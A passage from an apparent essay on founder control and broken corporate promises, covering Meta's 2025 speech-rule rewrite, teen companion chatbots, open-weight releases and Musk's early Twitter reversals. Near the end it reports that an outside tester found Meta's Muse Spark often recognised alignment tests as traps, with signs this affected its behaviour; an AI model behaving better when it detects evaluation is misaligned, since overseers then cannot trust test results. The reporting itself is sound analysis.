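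Veto players can also break promises that require continuing action. Stasavage points out that a government whose revenue falls can keep paying its lenders only if it raises taxes or cuts spending, so a single veto player who refuses both can cause a default. Similarly, a company that promises an outside audit every year has to approve the money every year. If three people must all agree, and each independently does so half the time, the audit goes ahead only one time in eight. A founder deciding alone would fund it half the time. More vetoes therefore protect a promise to refrain from something, such as training on private messages, much better than a promise to keep doing something.

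The model keeps p constant, but pressure can change it for everyone at once. If a rival releases a much better model, the founder, the board and the head of safety may all become more willing to drop a promise in the same week. Their decisions are then no longer independent, and three vetoes protect the promise much less than the formula implies. North and Weingast found a similar problem with royal reputations, which failed when a war put the king's survival at risk.

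The formula would also count a policy as alive if the company had quietly stopped following it.

### What company studies have measured

The company studies described here measure share prices, profits, market values and ratings of social performance. None of them counts broken promises, so they relate to the question only indirectly.

*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, a 2005 study by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, comes closest to the idea of veto players. It starts from the idea that group decisions are compromises, so individual errors tend to cancel out. A group will reject more bad projects than one person would, and more good ones too. A company with a powerful chief executive should therefore have more very good and very bad results.

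They tested this on data from 1992 to 1999 for 336 companies in the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding financial firms and utilities. They measured power in three ways: whether the chief executive was a founder, whether no other manager sat on the board, and whether the chief executive also held the other top titles. For each month, they calculated the gap between a company's share return and the return expected from the movement of the whole market. They checked whether these gaps were larger under powerful chief executives, after allowing for company size, age, debt, industry and the chief executive's shareholding.

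The gaps were about 18.5% larger when a founder was chief executive. In a second test, individual companies' returns varied about 22% more over the eight years under founders. Having no other manager on the board had a smaller effect, about 5% in the first test, and holding several titles had no clear effect on share returns. Although their results varied more, founder-led companies had higher profits relative to their assets and higher market values on average.

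The effect of founders was concentrated in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, and was close to zero in industries where they have little, such as petroleum products. AI development is probably closer to the first group, because its leaders have wide choice over what to build and when to release it. However, the data end long before today's AI companies existed.

Adams and colleagues measured founder status and job titles, but not voting control. One of their tests came closer by checking whether returns varied more when the chief executive helped choose new directors, which happened in 40% of their yearly observations. They found no link. This is only slight evidence against the idea that power over the board makes a company erratic, because helping to choose candidates is a much weaker power than holding a majority of the votes.

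Variable returns are also a poor measure of policy reversals. A founder who makes one big bet and sticks to it for ten years can cause large swings in the share price without changing any policy.

Studies of dual-class firms mostly examine whether unequal voting rights affect a company's value. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) followed American companies from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class firms were valued more highly when they went public, possibly because of their founders' vision and skill, but this advantage tended to fade as the firms aged. In an earlier version of the study, which covered listings from 1980 to 2015, dual-class firms were worth 11% more than similar single-class firms at the end of the year in which they listed (*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). The premium tended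 to disappear about six years after listing, according to Mendoza College of Business, where Cremers teaches.

The authors suggest that the advantage fades because the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the company widens over time. As it widens, the person who makes a bad decision bears less of the loss. If that is right, the case for trusting a founder's vision is strongest in a company's first years on the stock market. Meta listed in 2012 and is well past that stage, while SpaceX has barely begun it. However, an average across hundreds of firms is weak evidence about either company. Investors may also value a company more highly because it is willing to drop an expensive promise.

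Research on social performance relates more closely to how companies treat people outside them, but its results conflict. Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, found that dual-class firms scored lower on social responsibility the more insiders' votes exceeded their economic stake. The link was mainly with how firms treated their employees and local communities. IGOPP (2023), a Canadian governance institute, reports that family-controlled firms are more committed to social and environmental standards and survive longer.

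Part of the disagreement may come from the kinds of company involved. A family can control a firm without extra votes if it owns most of it, whereas Forst and colleagues were measuring the extra votes. A family that expects to pass a business on to its children also has reasons to protect its name that first-generation founders such as Zuckerberg and Musk may not share.

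## Deciding without the usual consultation: Meta's speech rules of January 2025

Meta rewrote its rules on speech on 7 January 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, a video posted on Instagram, Zuckerberg (2025) said the company would stop using fact-checkers in the United States, drop many restrictions on speech about immigration and gender, and take down fewer posts automatically. He bypassed Meta's established procedure for changing these rules, which usually took months, and most of the company's 72,000 employees found out when the public did.

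### What the company had promised

Meta, then called Facebook, began working with outside fact-checkers in 2016, after complaints that false stories had spread during that year's presidential election. The company showed a post to fewer people if a fact-checker rated it "false". The programme was a policy, so ending it did not in itself break a promise.

Zuckerberg had also argued in 2019 that private companies should not be making so many important decisions about speech "on our own". He wrote this in a letter that Facebook (2019) released with the charter for its Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. A month later he called for new institutions to share these decisions, in a speech at Georgetown University that Facebook published as *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019). According to Business Insider,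 he said building the Board mattered to him because "I'm not always going to be here".

These are statements of belief rather than promises. In the letter, Zuckerberg promised to carry out the Board's rulings on posts, act on its policy advice in some way, protect its independence, and give it information and resources, but not to consult it before changing a rule.

Meta came closer to such a promise on 12 November 2024, eight weeks before the announcement. Meta (2024) stated that "whenever" its Content Policy team revised the Community Standards, its public rulebook, it sought out the people most affected and posted a summary of what it had heard. It listed LGBTQI+ people among the groups it made a particular effort to reach. The statement described Meta's policy at the time but did not commit the company to keeping it. Read literally, it also covered only revisions by the Content Policy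 team, and a small group around Zuckerberg wrote the January 2025 revision.

### How Meta normally changes a rule

The usual route runs through a meeting called the Policy Forum, which took place twice a month when Facebook (2019) described it. A change goes through roughly these steps:

1. Policy staff give the forum a "heads up", a short presentation on a problem they plan to work on.
2. They consult people inside and outside the company, study the research and data, and prepare options.
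3. Specialists return to the forum with a recommendation, and the wider group discusses it.
4. Staff prepare the new rule for use. Once it is in force, Meta publishes the minutes and records the change in a public log.

The first three steps come from Facebook's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018). Meta's *Policy Forum Minutes*, a later version of the same page, lists lawyers, counterterrorism specialists, product managers and staff who work on safety and human rights among those present.

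The forum gives people who know the subject a chance to object before a rule changes. However, they are all employees, and Meta does not describe them as having a veto. The public record had also become sparser before 2025. When Meta updated its list of minutes in November 2024, the most recent year on it was 2023. Meta publishes minutes only after a rule takes effect, which may explain part of the gap.

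### From Mar-a-Lago to the announcement

The New York Times published the fullest account of the decision after interviewing more than a dozen current and former employees, executives and advisers. Deccan Herald also carried the article.

Zuckerberg visited President-elect Donald Trump at his Mar-a-Lago estate in Florida over Thanksgiving in November 2024. Afterwards he decided to make sweeping changes to Meta's speech rules. He put together a group of no more than a dozen people, including Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive close to the Republican Party, Kevin Martin, who ran US policy, and David Ginsberg, who ran communications. He told them there must be no leaks. They worked through video meetings and late-night group chats over the holidays and were ready by New Year's Day. Zuckerberg led the rewrite of the hate speech policy. The effort took six weeks.

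People across Meta's policy division usually read and comment on major revisions, but most had no chance to do so this time, and the announcement surprised even policy and integrity staff. Meta executives had already told Trump officials about the change, according to *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, another New York Times report. The evening before the announcement, Kaplan phoned leading conservative influencers one by one.

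The group of a dozen people deliberated for six weeks, but their task was to turn changes Zuckerberg had already decided on into policy. Kaplan and Martin enthusiastically supported the plan, and the Times reporters describe nobody in the group arguing against it.

Much of this account rests on unnamed sources, and some employees were furious about the changes. Meta declined to comment. Zuckerberg's own words support the account of who decided. On 10 January he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he now had a much greater command of what he thought the policy should be, and that "this is how it's going to be going forward".

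Mark Zuckerberg did not need majority voting control to change Meta's speech rules, or any other content rule. The Times reporters mention that he had shared his worries about progressives policing speech with Marc Andreessen, one of Meta's directors, but they describe no debate or vote by the full board. A hired chief executive facing the same incoming president might have made the same changes, but would have had a stronger reason to win over the directors first.

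### What changed

Meta renamed its "Hate Speech" policy "Hateful Conduct" and deleted or narrowed several bans. The Oversight Board compared the old and new wording in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a ruling on two posts about transgender people. The table combines that comparison with Zuckerberg's announcement.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts in the US | Outside fact-checkers rate them | Users write notes to add context |
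| Claims that a protected group does not or should not exist | Banned, in the most serious category | Ban deleted |
| Calling people mentally ill or abnormal | Banned as an insult | Allowed if based on gender or sexual orientation |
| Calls to exclude people by sex or gender | Published exception for health and support groups only | Exception also covers bathrooms, sports and specific schools |
| Automatic filters | Look for any violation | Look for illegal and serious violations; lesser ones wait for a user's report |

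Meta also lifted a ban on blaming particular races for spreading the coronavirus, began recommending more political posts, and said it would move its moderation teams out of California.

Part of the new wording published rules that Meta's moderators were already applying. Their confidential guidance had allowed calls to exclude transgender athletes from sports, and had allowed similar calls about bathrooms if a specialist team approved the post. The January text made both exceptions public and let any moderator apply the second. The Board found these rules more transparent, though it worried about other parts of the change.

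The training materials caused confusion. Employees told the Times that moderators were to remove the statement "white people have mental illness" and leave up "gay people have mental illness". The new rule does require this, because its exception covers sexual orientation but not race. After The Intercept published excerpts, Meta locked its staff out of the documents.

### Zuckerberg's reasons

Zuckerberg's main argument was that the old system made too many mistakes. He said that if filters wrongly remove just 1% of posts, that affects millions of people. He acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" under the new rules.

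A hypothetical example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose users publish a million posts, of which 5,000 break a rule. A filter removes 90% of the violating posts, or 4,500, and wrongly removes 0.5% of the harmless ones, or 4,975. More than half of the removed posts are harmless, even though the filter leaves up 99.5% of harmless posts. Suppose Meta then raises the confidence level required for removal, so that the filter removes 60% of the violating posts and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Wrongful removals fall from 4,975 to about 500, while the number of violating posts left up rises from 500 to 2,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the answer may differ between spam and incitement, or between a calm country and one at war.

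People outside the company shared the complaint about filters. The EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automatic flagging had caused mistakes, and noted reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would relax its restrictions uniformly, not only on controversial topics in US politics.

The argument about errors supports changing the filters. It has less to do with the hateful-conduct rules, where Meta changed what counts as a violation. Zuckerberg justified that change by arguing that the restrictions were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He also accused the fact-checkers of political bias. Fact-checking groups replied that they had never decided what Meta did with the posts they checked.

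Trump's victory probably explains the timing of the changes better than it explains Zuckerberg's views. Zuckerberg denied to Rogan that he had made the changes to appease Trump, but agreed that the election had influenced him. He said that waiting until after it let him take a "cultural pulse". His denial is hard to accept fully because he decided after a visit to Trump, his executives briefed Trump's officials, and in the video he promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship. But there is also evidence that he believed in the changes. Sources in the Times account describe his years of irritation with pressure to police speech, and he had defended free expression at Georgetown in 2019. He cited that speech in the video as proof that his views had not changed, but did not mention that it had also called for institutions to share such decisions.

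### What the Oversight Board could do about it

A user who has lost an appeal to Meta can take the case to the Oversight Board, which chooses a small number of cases to hear. The Board's ruling on whether a post stays up binds Meta, even if Zuckerberg disagrees, unless obeying it could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to respond to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

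Zuckerberg can vote out Meta's directors, but he cannot dismiss members of its Oversight Board. Clegg (2020), in *Welcoming the Oversight Board*, explained that Facebook had picked the first four co-chairs and helped them choose the next sixteen members, but could not remove any of them. Meta funds the Board through a trust. The Board can veto Meta's decisions on individual posts, but Zuckerberg does not need its approval to change the rules.

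Meta did not consult the Oversight Board before the January changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. In rulings on 11 cases published together on 23 April 2025 (Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*), the Board found that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" and had not said publicly what human rights checks, if any, it had made first. The nearest thing in the case to a broken commitment concerns the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which Meta has publicly committed itself to and which the Board asked it to live up to.

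A majority of the Board agreed with Meta that the two posts about transgender people should stay up under both the old and new rules. But the Board ordered Meta to take down two posts attacking migrants and three that had supported violence during riots in Britain in 2024. The January changes did not affect any of the 11 outcomes.

It made 17 recommendations, among them that Meta should:

- assess how the new rules affect LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and users in poorer countries, and report on this every six months;
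- check whether weaker automatic detection does more damage in countries in crisis;
- keep comparing users' notes with fact-checking, especially where false information could endanger people;
- remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules, because the wording should be neutral.

In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta replied to four of the recommendations that it was "assessing feasibility". It added that it had assessed the risks before 7 January and considered safeguards such as other policies and user reports. If so, there was more review than the Times account suggests. But Meta gave no findings and did not say who had made the assessment. In 2026 The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine, reported that Meta had still not removed the term "transgenderism".

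Meta has a better record on the Board's advice in general, though the totals overstate it. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted "implementation or progress" on 74% of more than 300 recommendations, but progress can mean very little. In its list for the second half of 2025, Meta marked six of 43 policy recommendations as complete, 34 as in progress and three as long-term.

### What happened to the new system

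Meta's Community Notes, which users write, cover far fewer posts than fact-checking labels did. A note appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In its first year and a half in the United States, the program had 1.4 million contributors and published just over 50,000 notes, or about 2,800 a month, according to Meta figures reported in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). In the European Union, where fact-checking continued, Meta labelled 49.34 million items in 2025, or about 4.1 million a month.

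The gap comes partly from design. Once a fact-checker has rated a claim, software can label every copy of it, while a note covers only one copy. The two markets also differ, and Mündges, who argues for fact-checking, found no figures for the old American programme to compare with. Meta's most favourable figure is that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026. Many may have seen it on a post that had already spread widely, since notes take time to appear and do not reduce a post's reach.

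It is harder to establish whether Meta now makes fewer mistakes. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised it for wrongly removing an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and for wrongly restricting advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board said Meta had "more work to do" on its 2025 promise. Two prominent errors are not enough to estimate the overall rate, and the Board also complained that Meta publishes no measure of how well its enforcement works during elections. Any later improvement could be due to the more advanced AI that Meta has begun to use for moderation, announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), rather than the 2025 changes. On harm to users, GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group that has criticised Meta's rules, reported a rise in hostile content after the change, according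 to The Advocate.

Meta has been slower and more open about expanding Community Notes abroad. In November 2025 the Oversight Board accepted its request for advice on which countries to leave out (Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2025)). The Board answered in March 2026 that notes could be dangerous in repressive countries and during tense elections and conflicts, and asked to see Meta's criteria for choosing countries. Meta agreed in June to carry out part of this advice. On 9 September it started tests in 16 Latin American countries, where the notes are not yet visible to the public, and said it hoped eventually to end fact-checking there (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)).

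The next day the Oversight Board (2026) replied that it had not received the first report on the criteria. It added that Meta had told it that notes and fact-checking served different purposes, which is hard to reconcile with replacing one with the other. Meta had asked the Board where to introduce notes, but not whether they should replace fact-checkers, which Zuckerberg had already decided for the United States in January 2025.

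Twenty months after the announcement, Meta was extending the new system. The rushed decision has lasted because the person who made it has not changed his mind and nobody else can reverse it, which is consistent with the veto-player model.

Some of the older rules survived too. Fact-checking continues outside the United States, including in the 16 test countries for now. Meta still removes false information that could lead directly to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, and it still bans direct attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or gender identity. The Oversight Board can still enforce those bans one post at a time. In its 2026 ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board found that a deepfake of a local politician contained hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up.

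## Overruling staff and changing course: Meta's teen chatbots and open models

Most of Meta's policy staff had no chance to object to the speech rules of January 2025. A year earlier, safety staff did warn of risks when Meta was deciding how teenagers could use its companion chatbots. Internal documents suggest that Zuckerberg overruled colleagues who wanted parental controls. Meta announced such controls about nineteen months later, after two embarrassing press investigations and with a trial approaching.

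Zuckerberg has also changed course on whether outsiders may download Meta's best models. He argued for allowing this in 2024 and sounded more cautious in 2025. Meta kept its new flagship model closed in April 2026, then released a later version that October.

### Zuckerberg's part in the chatbot decision

Meta's "AI characters" on Instagram are companion chatbots, which play a character such as a friend or a romantic partner. The evidence about how Meta set the rules for minors comes from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, whose office obtained internal company documents that became public on 26 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, the documents show that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

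The two documents that bear most directly on Zuckerberg's role are a summary of a February 2024 meeting and a March 2024 exchange between two employees. According to the summary, Zuckerberg supported blocking explicit conversations with younger teens. In the exchange, quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

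The two positions are compatible. A ban on explicit conversations works only as well as the model follows it, while parental controls let a family switch the chatbot off whether or not the ban works. The safety staff's warning was a reason not to rely on the ban alone. A ban on explicit conversations with younger teens also leaves open what the chatbot may write to a seventeen-year-old, and whether it may flirt with a younger child without becoming explicit.

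The switch would have protected only the children whose parents used it. Suppose 100,000 teenagers each try once a month to get a sexual reply, and the ban stops 99% of attempts, so 1,000 succeed. If a tenth of parents turn the chatbot off, and their children are typical, 900 still succeed. Those parents can be sure that their own child isn't getting sexual replies from the chatbot, but the total falls by only a tenth.

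Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages. "Mark decision" is an employee's report of what managers had told staff about him, so the claim passed through at least two people. Managers who want to end an argument have a reason to cite the founder, and at Meta doing so ends arguments whether or not he has thought about the question. Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". That may be fair, but it is not a denial that the message is genuine.

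The Wall Street Journal had also reported in April 2025, nine months before the documents came out, that Zuckerberg had wanted looser limits on the chatbots. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers. The Journal's sources may have been the same people who lost the argument in 2024, so the report and the documents are not necessarily independent. Together they make it likely that Zuckerberg favoured a less restricted product, but they are weaker evidence that he personally rejected parental controls.

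The safety staff knew the danger and argued about it, but they had no power to stop the launch. They would have needed a veto over offering the chatbots to minors without a safeguard. A veto over changes to safeguards would not have helped, because none existed yet.

### From refusal to pause

The Journal's April 2025 investigation found that Meta's chatbots could take part in sexual fantasy with minors, and that users could direct a chatbot to play a minor in a sexual conversation. In August, the press obtained an internal Meta document on what the chatbots were allowed to write. Engadget described its line between sensual and sexual conversation as "pretty hazy". Some passages also allowed the chatbots to argue racist ideas. Meta replied that the offending passages were hypothetical examples, not policy, and that it had removed them. But examples in a rulebook show reviewers what to accept,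 so the distinction is weaker than Meta's reply suggests.

In October 2025 Meta announced plans for parental controls over AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until the new version was ready. A spokesperson described this as "delivering on our promise of parental controls for AI".

The March 2024 refusal broke no known promise. The October 2025 plan reversed it by tightening the rules, and the pause went further by removing the product for teenagers altogether. The disclosed messages don't show who made these later decisions. Zuckerberg may have changed his mind, or he may have let others act once the subject became a liability.

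The pause came the week before the documents became public and less than two weeks before the trial began. Meta was a party to the case, so it knew the trial date and which documents it had handed over. It had announced the controls three months earlier, but the timing of the pause still fits outside pressure better than a change of mind by Meta's leadership.

A single decision maker can fix a dangerous product quickly, but only after agreeing that something is wrong. At Meta, one person's control seems to have delayed a fix for more than a year and a half.

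### What the New Mexico courts decided

The chatbots were a small part of the lawsuit. New Mexico filed it on 5 December 2023 and amended it in January 2024, before the meeting and the exchange about parental controls. The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing on the case, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), summarises the state's claims as deceptive statements about safety, algorithms that steered children toward harm, weak age checks and addictive design.

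The first phase, a jury trial, ended on 24 March 2026. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that jurors found Meta had misled the public about the risks of sexual exploitation and of harm to young users' mental health on its sites. They counted 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

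The judge told jurors to base the count on how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. The $375 million is therefore a penalty for misinforming young users, not a measure of harm done by chatbots.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury in May to decide whether Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the community at large. He ruled on 6 August that they had substantially contributed to one, and compared their effects on children to pollution from a factory. He ordered Meta to change its products over five years and to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage, which brings the total to $942 million.

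The judge's main finding on chatbots, in a single paragraph of New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), is that the harm "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He relied on Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, who testified that adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create sexualised interactions, and described the dangers to users under 18. The paragraph doesn't mention Zuckerberg or the argument over parental controls. The judge also ordered safeguards for AI chatbots, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026), but the state left them off its list of the main reforms. Attributing the $942 million to the "Mark decision" therefore goes further than the judgment supports.

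Evidence at the trial also covered Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to make end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger, so that only the people in a conversation could read it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta employees had calculated the effect on the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. The trade-off is harder than the one over chatbots, because encryption also protects millions of people from criminals and from surveillance, including by Meta. A careful board could have reached the same decision. The calculation shows that staff had studied the harm to child safety, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg ignored it.

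Meta said it would appeal both the March verdict and the August order, and there was no public report of a ruling on either appeal by early December 2026. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reported that the ordered changes would apply only to children in New Mexico and that Meta had no deadline to introduce them. Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state in March 2024.

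The two awards are small for Meta, together less than 1% of the $115 billion to $135 billion in capital spending it told investors to expect in 2026. With a stake of about 13%, Zuckerberg would bear roughly $122 million of the loss. The company may worry more about the number of similar cases, and Zuckerberg's voting control gives him no say in how courts rule on them. More than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have filed public nuisance suits against social media companies, according to Fox Business.

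In October 2026, a separate New Mexico case about privacy led to a much larger award against Meta, of $25 billion (Global News, *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*, 2026).

### What Zuckerberg said about open models in 2024

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A company releases open weights when it lets anyone download those numbers and run the model on their own machines. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's computers and never get a copy of the model.

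The difference matters for safety because a company can update a closed model, watch for misuse and cut off an abusive customer. It cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, and users can train an open model further so that it refuses fewer requests. Zuckerberg can stop Meta's open releases whenever he likes, but his decision would only affect future models.

Meta prefers the term "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, objected in July 2023. It said Llama 2, an early Meta model, did not qualify because its licence restricted how people could use it.

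Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it alongside Llama 3.1, which Meta claimed offered better performance for its cost than closed models. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had, with the free system Linux overtaking its closed competitors. He also wanted to avoid depending on another company's platform, as Meta depends on Apple's for its phone apps.

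Meta also had commercial reasons for releasing its models openly. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could run AI on their own cloud services and offer it cheaply, while Meta had no cloud business. Open release let Meta work with those companies instead. Zuckerberg added in the letter that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

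Zuckerberg's statement that "Meta is committed to open source AI" sounds like a commitment, but it names no model, date or action, so it is hard to say what would break it. He also wrote that Llama's path to becoming the industry standard was to be competitive, efficient and open "generation after generation". This describes what Meta would have to do to reach a goal, and if Meta gave up that goal, it would no longer have that reason to keep releasing models.

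Zuckerberg published a strategy for open models in the language of commitment, but he did not promise to release the weights of every Llama model. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing* described it at the time as a long-term strategy. Developers could reasonably have expected more open models, but they could not point to a specific promise that Meta broke by stopping.

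### How Meta closed its flagship and reopened an older one

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement on AI that far exceeds human ability. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should reach the world "as broadly as possible", but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) took this to mean that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to leave open. Zuckerberg's wording was milder than that, since it would still allow Meta to release all its models openly.

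The statement at least gave developers some warning. A little over eight months later, on 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier open-source strategy. Meta used the model in its own products and offered selected partners a private preview. It said it hoped to open later versions, which is a weak commitment.

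On 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of smaller models that can run on a laptop. The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. His argument is more convincing for the industry than for Meta, where he alone decides which models to release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would also open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks".

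Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the model Meta had promised, so Meta kept its word if "weeks" is read loosely.

| Date | Model | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Open weights |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights |
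| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed, in Meta's products and a private preview |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Through Meta's developer service and coding tool |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Open weights |

The order of the last two rows matters because Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model when the company released its weights. It had been Meta's most advanced model on the market when the company promised to open it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Before releasing the weights, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its most capable series. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also compares the new series with a Muse Spark 1.3. Meta still described the open model as the most capable American open-weight model so far.

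The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it together. The licence lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta cites the freedom to run advanced models anywhere as a reason for the release, and says it wants everyone to have "access to the best models". Its practice doesn't go that far, since customers reach Muse Wonder through Meta's own services.

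### Cost, competition and safety

Zuckerberg signed the 2024 letter, the 2025 statement and the 2026 essay, so he speaks for Meta on open models. It is less certain who decided to make Muse Spark a closed model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, led the laboratory that built it, and no public record shows how he and Zuckerberg reached the decision. There is also no evidence that Zuckerberg overruled safety staff on Muse Spark, as the documents suggest he did on the chatbots.

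Any chief executive would have had a financial reason to reconsider open models. Meta spent $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, and its forecast for 2026 was at least 59% higher. It had also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI, in a deal that brought him to Meta. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta did not sell access to its models has since weakened, because Meta now has a paid coding tool and a service through which developers use its models, and free model weights can compete with both.

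Competition is at least as good an explanation. Critics had panned Llama 4, and Meta rebuilt its AI systems almost from scratch over the next nine months. *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (The Next Web, 2026) interpreted the closed release as a way to keep the new designs from rivals while Meta caught up. By August, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were releasing open models nearly as capable as the best American ones. Nolan suggested that returning to open models would set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic and strengthen its case for government support.

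An explanation that fits both closing and opening models deserves some suspicion, because it could fit almost anything. But this one does predict which models Meta would open. A company that wants the benefits of openness without helping its closest rivals will release small models and its previous large model, as Meta has done so far.

Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason for caution in 2025, but it explains the timing poorly. According to accounts of the April launch, Meta presented its test results as evidence that Muse Spark was ready for use. The accounts do not report safety as its reason for withholding the weights. Meta said that in one test the model had refused 98% of the requests that could have helped someone develop a biological weapon, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

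That figure is reassuring for a model that runs on Meta's own servers, but much less so for one that people can download, since they can train the refusals away. Meta's test results also call for some caution because the company had admitted using specially tuned, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published scores, although those tests measured ability, not safety.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark was more likely than any other model it had examined to detect that it was being tested. The model often identified test scenarios as "alignment traps". If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Meta investigated and found early signs that detecting a test might affect the model's behaviour in a small subset of its alignment tests, but concluded that this was "not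 a blocking concern for release".

That conclusion may have been reasonable for a closed model, which Meta could correct or withdraw, but the same doubt matters more for an open release. Before opening Muse Spark 1.2, Meta gave it additional safety training and tested it against the company's safety framework. Meta reported strong safeguards and said the model had met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results alongside the weights, but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon". If outside experts found a problem in that report, they could warn people, but Meta could no longer recall the model.

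Meta opened a stronger version of a model it had kept closed six months earlier. If safety had been the main constraint, the company should have become more reluctant to open its models as they grew more capable, though extra safety training may account for part of the change. Zuckerberg's 2025 statement would also allow Meta to open one model and hold back a more powerful one, so the evidence does not show that his concern about safety was insincere.

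A chief executive without voting control might have made the same choices, but Zuckerberg could make them in quick succession without risking his job, even after a failed model and while Meta was spending enormous sums. His public statements also commit him to little. In August he said that Meta would resume releasing some of its models, so he could keep Muse Wonder closed without breaking a promise.

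## Promises made by a sole owner: Twitter and X

Elon Musk announced most of his early decisions at Twitter in his own posts, so outsiders can date his promises and reversals more precisely than they can date Zuckerberg's decisions at Meta. He completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022. Within eight weeks he had dropped a promise to consult a council before restoring banned accounts, and Twitter had suspended an account he had promised to leave alone. It had also suspended several journalists and banned links to rival networks, then largely reversed both decisions within days.

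| Earlier position | What Twitter did next | Time between | Musk's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October: no major content decisions or reinstatements until a council meets | Restored Donald Trump's account on 19 November without a council | 22 days | Users voted for it; activists had broken a deal |
| 6 November: the account tracking Musk's plane can stay | Suspended it on 14 December | 38 days | Danger to his family |
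| 15 December: journalists suspended for allegedly sharing his location | Restored most of them by 18 December | 3 days | User polls |
| 18 December: no links to seven rival networks | Withdrew the ban that evening | Less than a day | The ban was a mistake |

### The content moderation council

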